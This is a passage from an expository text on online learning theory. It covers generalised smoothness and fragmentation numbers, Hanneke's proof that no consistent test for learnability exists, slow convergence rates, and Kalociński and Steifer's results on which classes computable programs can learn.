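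Suppose μ_U does not go to zero. Then for some ε > 0 there are infinitely many disjoint sets, each with probability at least ε under some permitted distribution. The opponent indexes these sets by the rational numbers and repeatedly halves an interval of these numbers. In each round it aims at the set in the middle, hits it with probability at least ε/2, and gives it the label the learner is less likely to predict. It also makes each remaining interval so short that earlier points are unlikely to lie inside it, so the final threshold fits the labels the learner has seen. The learner's expected share of mistakes is at least ε/8. The opponent can calculate the whole plan in advance, so even an oblivious opponent defeats the learner if U is not generalised smooth.

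The next step is to construct the base measure μ₀. For a given ε, we list permitted distributions, adding another whenever it gives probability at least ε to a set that has far less probability under every distribution already listed. If the list never ended, there would be infinitely many disjoint sets of probability at least ε/2, which is impossible if μ_U goes to zero as required. So the list is finite, and μ₀ is a mixture of the distributions in the lists for ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

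Conversely, generalised smoothness is sufficient even against adaptive opponents. For any z > 0, one can replace the points where the opponent's density is too high with a dummy point. In expectation, this affects at most a share ρ(z) of the rounds. The remaining sequence is smooth in the ordinary sense, with σ = z/(2ρ(z)), so the earlier bounds apply.

The proof suggests measuring how much freedom U gives the opponent by the *fragmentation number* N(ε). This is the largest number of disjoint sets such that each has probability at least ε under some permitted distribution. It is finite for every ε > 0 exactly when U is generalised smooth.

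| Permitted distributions | N(0.1) | Every class of finite VC dimension learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The uniform distribution on an interval | 10 | Yes |
| Smooth relative to length, σ = 0.01 | 1,000 | Yes |
| A peak anywhere on the circle | 100 | Yes |
| Uniform on any vertical line in a square | Infinite | No |
| All distributions on an interval | Infinite | No |

A learner that knows U can keep its regret at most of order √(dT·ln(T·N(ε))) + εT, for whichever ε gives the lowest bound. Blanchard and colleagues also give learners that do not need to know U. Empirical risk minimisation is enough when the labels fit the class, and a more complex algorithm, R-Cover, handles arbitrary labels. The regret bounds for these learners grow with a power of the fragmentation number instead of its logarithm.

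### How the guarantee differs from universal consistency

Generalised smoothness implies Dasgupta and So's uniform domination, so with probability one, the long-run share of points that fall in a set A is at most ρ(μ₀(A)). This bound goes to zero as A shrinks to the empty set. If the opponent ignores the learner's predictions, the resulting process therefore satisfies CS, and hence SMV, and is learnable for every measurable target function.

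Universal consistency means that the share of mistakes vanishes for every function, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees a small share for all functions. Suppose points are drawn independently and uniformly from an interval divided into a billion equal cells, and a coin toss sets the label of each cell. Any learner will then err in nearly half of the first million rounds. If the function is a threshold instead, the midpoint rule makes at most about 21 mistakes on average over the same number of rounds.

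Conversely, many learnable processes do not come from any generalised smooth set. The doubling sequence is learnable only because it stays at each point for so long. If a set U contains a point mass for each point in the sequence, an opponent drawing from U may move to a new point in every round.

Long-run success on a single class need not imply a common horizon. Blanchard and colleagues give countable classes as an example, since a learner can work through a list of the functions. For thresholds at rational numbers, this learner makes finitely many mistakes whichever threshold is correct, but for any horizon T, some threshold and some sequence of points make a deterministic learner err in all T rounds. If U allows eventual success on every generalised threshold class, however, it is generalised smooth, and so every class of finite VC dimension has a finite horizon for each ε.

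## Can success be predicted, timed or computed?

The theorems on universal consistency give a learner neither a horizon nor a way to find out whether its process is learnable. For some function classes, no computer program can do what an abstract rule can.

### Testing for learnability

Suppose someone watches the points arrive and wants to decide whether the process satisfies SMV. Hanneke defines a *hypothesis test* as a sequence of functions, one for each n, that take the first n points and return yes or no. A test may use random bits, but it needs no labels because learnability depends only on the points. The test is *consistent* if the probability of a yes tends to 1 under every learnable process and the probability of a no tends to 1 under every other process. This requirement is weak because the test need not be right in any particular round.

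Hanneke proves that no consistent test exists if the space of points is infinite. For any given test, the proof builds a fixed sequence on which the test fails, using an endless supply of distinct points w₀, w₁, w₂, …:

1. Repeat w₀ until the test answers yes with probability above one half.
2. Then move to a new point in every round until the test answers no with probability above one half.
3. Go back to step 1.

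If the sequence stays in step 1 forever, it ends up repeating a single point, so it is learnable, but from then on the probability of a yes never exceeds one half. If it stays in step 2 forever, it is unlearnable, but the probability of a no never exceeds one half. Otherwise, the test's answer keeps changing, so neither probability tends to 1 and the test fails whether or not the sequence is learnable.

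For example, suppose a test outputs yes whenever distinct points make up less than 10 per cent of the rounds so far. The sequence repeats w₀ for 11 rounds, moves to a new point in round 12, returns to w₀ until round 21, and moves to another new point in round 22. A new point keeps appearing every ten rounds, so the sequence is unlearnable. If the test's threshold instead falls over time, such as 1/ln n in round n, the same construction gives a learnable sequence, with about T/ln T distinct points in the first T rounds. The test still switches between yes and no infinitely often.

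Hanneke mentions a simpler argument for uncountable spaces such as the interval from 0 to 1. Independent uniform draws form a learnable process, but almost every sequence they produce is unlearnable when treated as fixed, because no point repeats. If a test's probability of answering "learnable" tends to 1 on the random draws, it cannot tend to 0 on almost every one of these fixed sequences. Even someone who saw all infinitely many points could not tell whether they were drawn at random or fixed in advance.

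The same proof rules out consistent tests for inductive and self-adaptive learning, and for unbounded losses. In a finite space, every process is learnable, so a test that always outputs "learnable" is consistent.

Hanneke concludes that learnability has to be an assumption, because a learner cannot verify it from the data points. Any finite beginning can continue in a learnable or an unlearnable way. Even if the share of mistakes has been low so far, every later round could bring a new point. The learner can still choose a rule without verifying learnability, because Blanchard's capped nearest-neighbour rule works on every learnable process.

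A stronger assumption can make a test possible. Suppose we know that the number of distinct points in a sequence by round T is either at most √T for every T or at least T/100 for every T. After a million rounds, the first kind of sequence has at most 1,000 distinct points and the second has at least 10,000, so we can tell which kind we have by counting them.

### No general rate of convergence

Even if a process is learnable, the share of mistakes can fall as slowly as one likes. Suppose g(T) is any function that grows without limit, but by at most one per round, and g(T)/T goes to zero. Suppose also that a sequence moves to a new point whenever it has had fewer than g(T) distinct points, and otherwise repeats an old one. It then has about g(T) distinct points by round T, so it satisfies SMV.

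If fair coin tosses fix the labels in advance, any rule errs on about half of the new points, as in the proof that SMV is necessary. For almost every labelling, this gives about g(T)/2 mistakes in the long run. The memorising rule errs only on new points, so no rule can do substantially better. The table gives the expected number of mistakes for three choices of g.

| Distinct points by round T | Mistakes in 1,000 rounds | Mistakes in a million rounds | Share after a million rounds | Share after a trillion rounds |
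|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 16 | 500 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| T/ln T | 72 | 36,200 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| T/ln ln T | 259 | 190,400 | 19% | 15% |

When T rounds contain T/ln T distinct points, halving the share of mistakes requires squaring the number of rounds. With T/ln ln T distinct points, halving the share reached after a million rounds takes about 10⁸³ rounds.

A learner that knew one of these sequences in advance could still calculate a horizon, because the number of distinct points limits the memorising rule's mistakes for every target function. For random points in an uncountable space, there may be no limit that holds for every function. With independent uniform draws from an interval, the speed of learning depends on how finely the target function divides the interval. Suppose it divides the interval into cells with probabilities proportional to 1/(k(ln k)²), and a coin toss sets the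 label of each cell. The chance that the next draw lands in a new cell then falls only like 1/ln n. If the cell probabilities decrease even more slowly, learning is slower, although the points are drawn in the same way.

Slow learning is sometimes due to the learning rule. Bousquet and colleagues give classes for which a well-designed learner's risk falls exponentially on i.i.d. data, but some forms of empirical risk minimisation learn arbitrarily slowly.

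Restricting the functions can make learning much faster. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension d, a learner can keep to at most d mistakes on any sequence. Hanneke notes that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed in 1994 that, for i.i.d. points and a class of finite VC dimension, a learner can keep its expected number of mistakes over T rounds to the order of log T. For thresholds on a known sequence, a learner can keep to at most 19 mistakes in a million rounds, compared with the 36,200 in the table.

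For the class of all functions, the number of mistakes can grow at any rate slower than T, depending on the sequence, even if the learner knows the points in advance. In *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, by contrast, the number of mistakes is bounded or grows logarithmically.

If the bound on mistakes depends on the sequence, as it does for thresholds within finite blocks, a learner that has received only labels of 0 cannot determine how many more mistakes it will make.

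### Rules that no program can carry out

So far, a learning rule has been any mathematical function from past data to a prediction, including functions that no program can compute. One such rule learns every computable function on the sequence 1, 2, 3, … by going through a list of these functions and predicting with the first one that fits the labels so far. Suppose a program could also learn every computable function on this sequence. It would have to make a prediction after any finite series of labels, because every such series begins some computable function. We could then define a function whose label in each round is the opposite of the program's prediction. This function is computable, because we can run the program to find each label, but the program gets every label wrong and so doesn't learn it.

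This difficulty does not arise in the theory for arbitrary functions. When the points are whole numbers, the memorising rule is a short program, and it learns every function, computable or not, on every learnable process. Blanchard's capped rule can also be written as a program if every point has finitely many digits. Computability becomes a problem when a learner must use a known class of functions to predict labels for points it has never seen.

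*On Computable Online Learning* (2023) studies programs with a uniform mistake bound, and distinguishes having some finite bound from achieving the best possible one. Kalociński and Steifer require the number of mistakes to be finite on every realisable sequence, but don't require a uniform bound. The points in their game are whole numbers, since computers can only handle countable sets of inputs.

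A class is *listable* (in the literature, "recursively enumerably representable", or RER) if a program can list programs for exactly the functions in it. Results from 2023 and 2024 show that each listable class of finite Littlestone dimension has a program that learns it with a uniform mistake bound. Kalociński and Steifer prove that without the uniform bound, some listable classes are learnable with finitely many mistakes, but not by any program.

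The reason is that an opponent who keeps the labels realisable can use any function in the *closure* of the class. A function is in the closure if, for every n, some function in the class gives the same labels to the first n numbers.

If a learner succeeds on a function h in the closure, then after some finite sample its predictions for all numbers must agree with h. Otherwise the opponent could always pick a number that the learner would label differently from h, then reveal h's label, making the learner wrong every time. If the learner is a program, running it with this sample built in computes h. So no program can learn a class whose closure contains an uncomputable function.

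Kalociński and Steifer obtain such a class from a tree of finite strings. One version uses the halting problem, the task of deciding which programs eventually stop. It builds an infinite string from a list of all programs. Each program adds a 1 for every step it runs before halting, followed by a 0, or only a 0 if it never halts. If the first program halts after three steps, the second never halts and the third halts after two steps, the string begins 11100110. No program can compute the whole string, because such a program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

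A program can still check a finite string for errors. The check rejects any wrong halting time, but it rejects a claim that a program never halts only if that program halts within as many steps as the string has digits. The class contains every accepted string, followed by 0s forever. The class is listable and its closure is countable, so a rule that lists the closure and uses the first function that fits makes finitely many mistakes. But the closure contains the uncomputable string, so no program learns the class. Asking only for a vanishing share of mistakes would not help, because for any program the opponent has a sequence on which that program is wrong, or gives no answer, in every round.

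### Arbitrary labels

In the agnostic version of the game, the labels are arbitrary. The program may use random bits, but with probability one it must halt on every input. On every sequence, its expected regret against the best function in the class must grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

Kalociński and Steifer prove that, for any class, the following are equivalent:

- Some program learns the class in the agnostic sense.
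- Some program makes finitely many mistakes on every realisable sequence, and halts on every input, including samples that fit no function in the class.
- The closure is contained in some listable class.

If the third condition holds, a program can run through the list and use the first function that fits. When the labels are arbitrary, it can instead treat the listed functions as experts. Conversely, if a learner halts on every input, we can run it on every finite sample. Its predictions after each sample form a function, and the list of these functions covers the closure.

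A randomised agnostic learner must first be converted into one that uses no random bits. The new program takes a majority vote over the learner's possible random bits. Because the learner may never halt on some of them, the program waits in round k only until random bits with total probability at least 1 − 1/(k + 1)² have produced answers. The omitted probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds, so they do not affect the long-run result.

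Requiring programs to halt on every input changes which classes they can learn. If all programs are numbered from 0, we can define a class with one function for each program n that halts on every input. The function labels the numbers below n with 0 and n itself with 1, and it gives every later number the opposite of the label that program n predicts. No program that always halts can learn this class, because program n is wrong about every number after n on its own function.

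A learner that sometimes runs forever can learn this class. It predicts 0 until it first sees a label of 1, at the number m. Only the functions for programs 0 to m are then possible, so it searches those for one that fits all the labels so far. Each further mistake rules out one of these programs, so the learner makes at most m + 1 mistakes in total. The search may never end if the labels fit none of the functions, which can happen in the agnostic game but not on a realisable sequence.

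This class is not listable. Kalociński and Steifer show that if a program can learn a listable class from realisable labels, a program can also learn it in the agnostic sense. They prove this by listing only the samples that fit the class, on which the original learner is certain to halt.

### Predictions that fit the class

A *proper* learner normally has to predict with a function from the class. This requirement is too strict here, because the correct function may lie just outside the class. Kalociński and Steifer therefore call a learner proper if, after every realisable sample, its predictions for all numbers form a function in the closure of the class.

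They prove that a program can learn a listable class properly if and only if its closure is also listable. If the learning doesn't have to be proper, it is enough for the closure to lie inside a larger listable class.

To show that the two conditions differ, they build a class that defeats every program as a proper learner. Program e is responsible for functions that begin with e labels of 0 and then a 1. At first the class contains only one such function, with 0s ever after. The construction then watches what program e predicts for the next number:

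- If it never answers, it is not a learner for this class.
- If it predicts 1, no function in the closure agrees, so the program is not proper. The construction adds no more functions for it.
- If it predicts 0, the construction adds a function with one more 1 before the 0s. The opponent can now choose 1 as the label and make the prediction wrong. The construction then repeats the step for the following number.

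If program e keeps predicting 0, it is wrong infinitely often on the sequence in which the 1s never stop. Every function in the closure has at most one unbroken run of 1s, which may be infinite. The class of all functions with at most one such run is listable, so a program can learn the original class using this larger list, but its predictions will sometimes fall outside the closure.

For classes that are not listable, Kalociński and Steifer leave open exactly when a program can succeed on realisable sequences. The corresponding question for uniform mistake bounds is also open.
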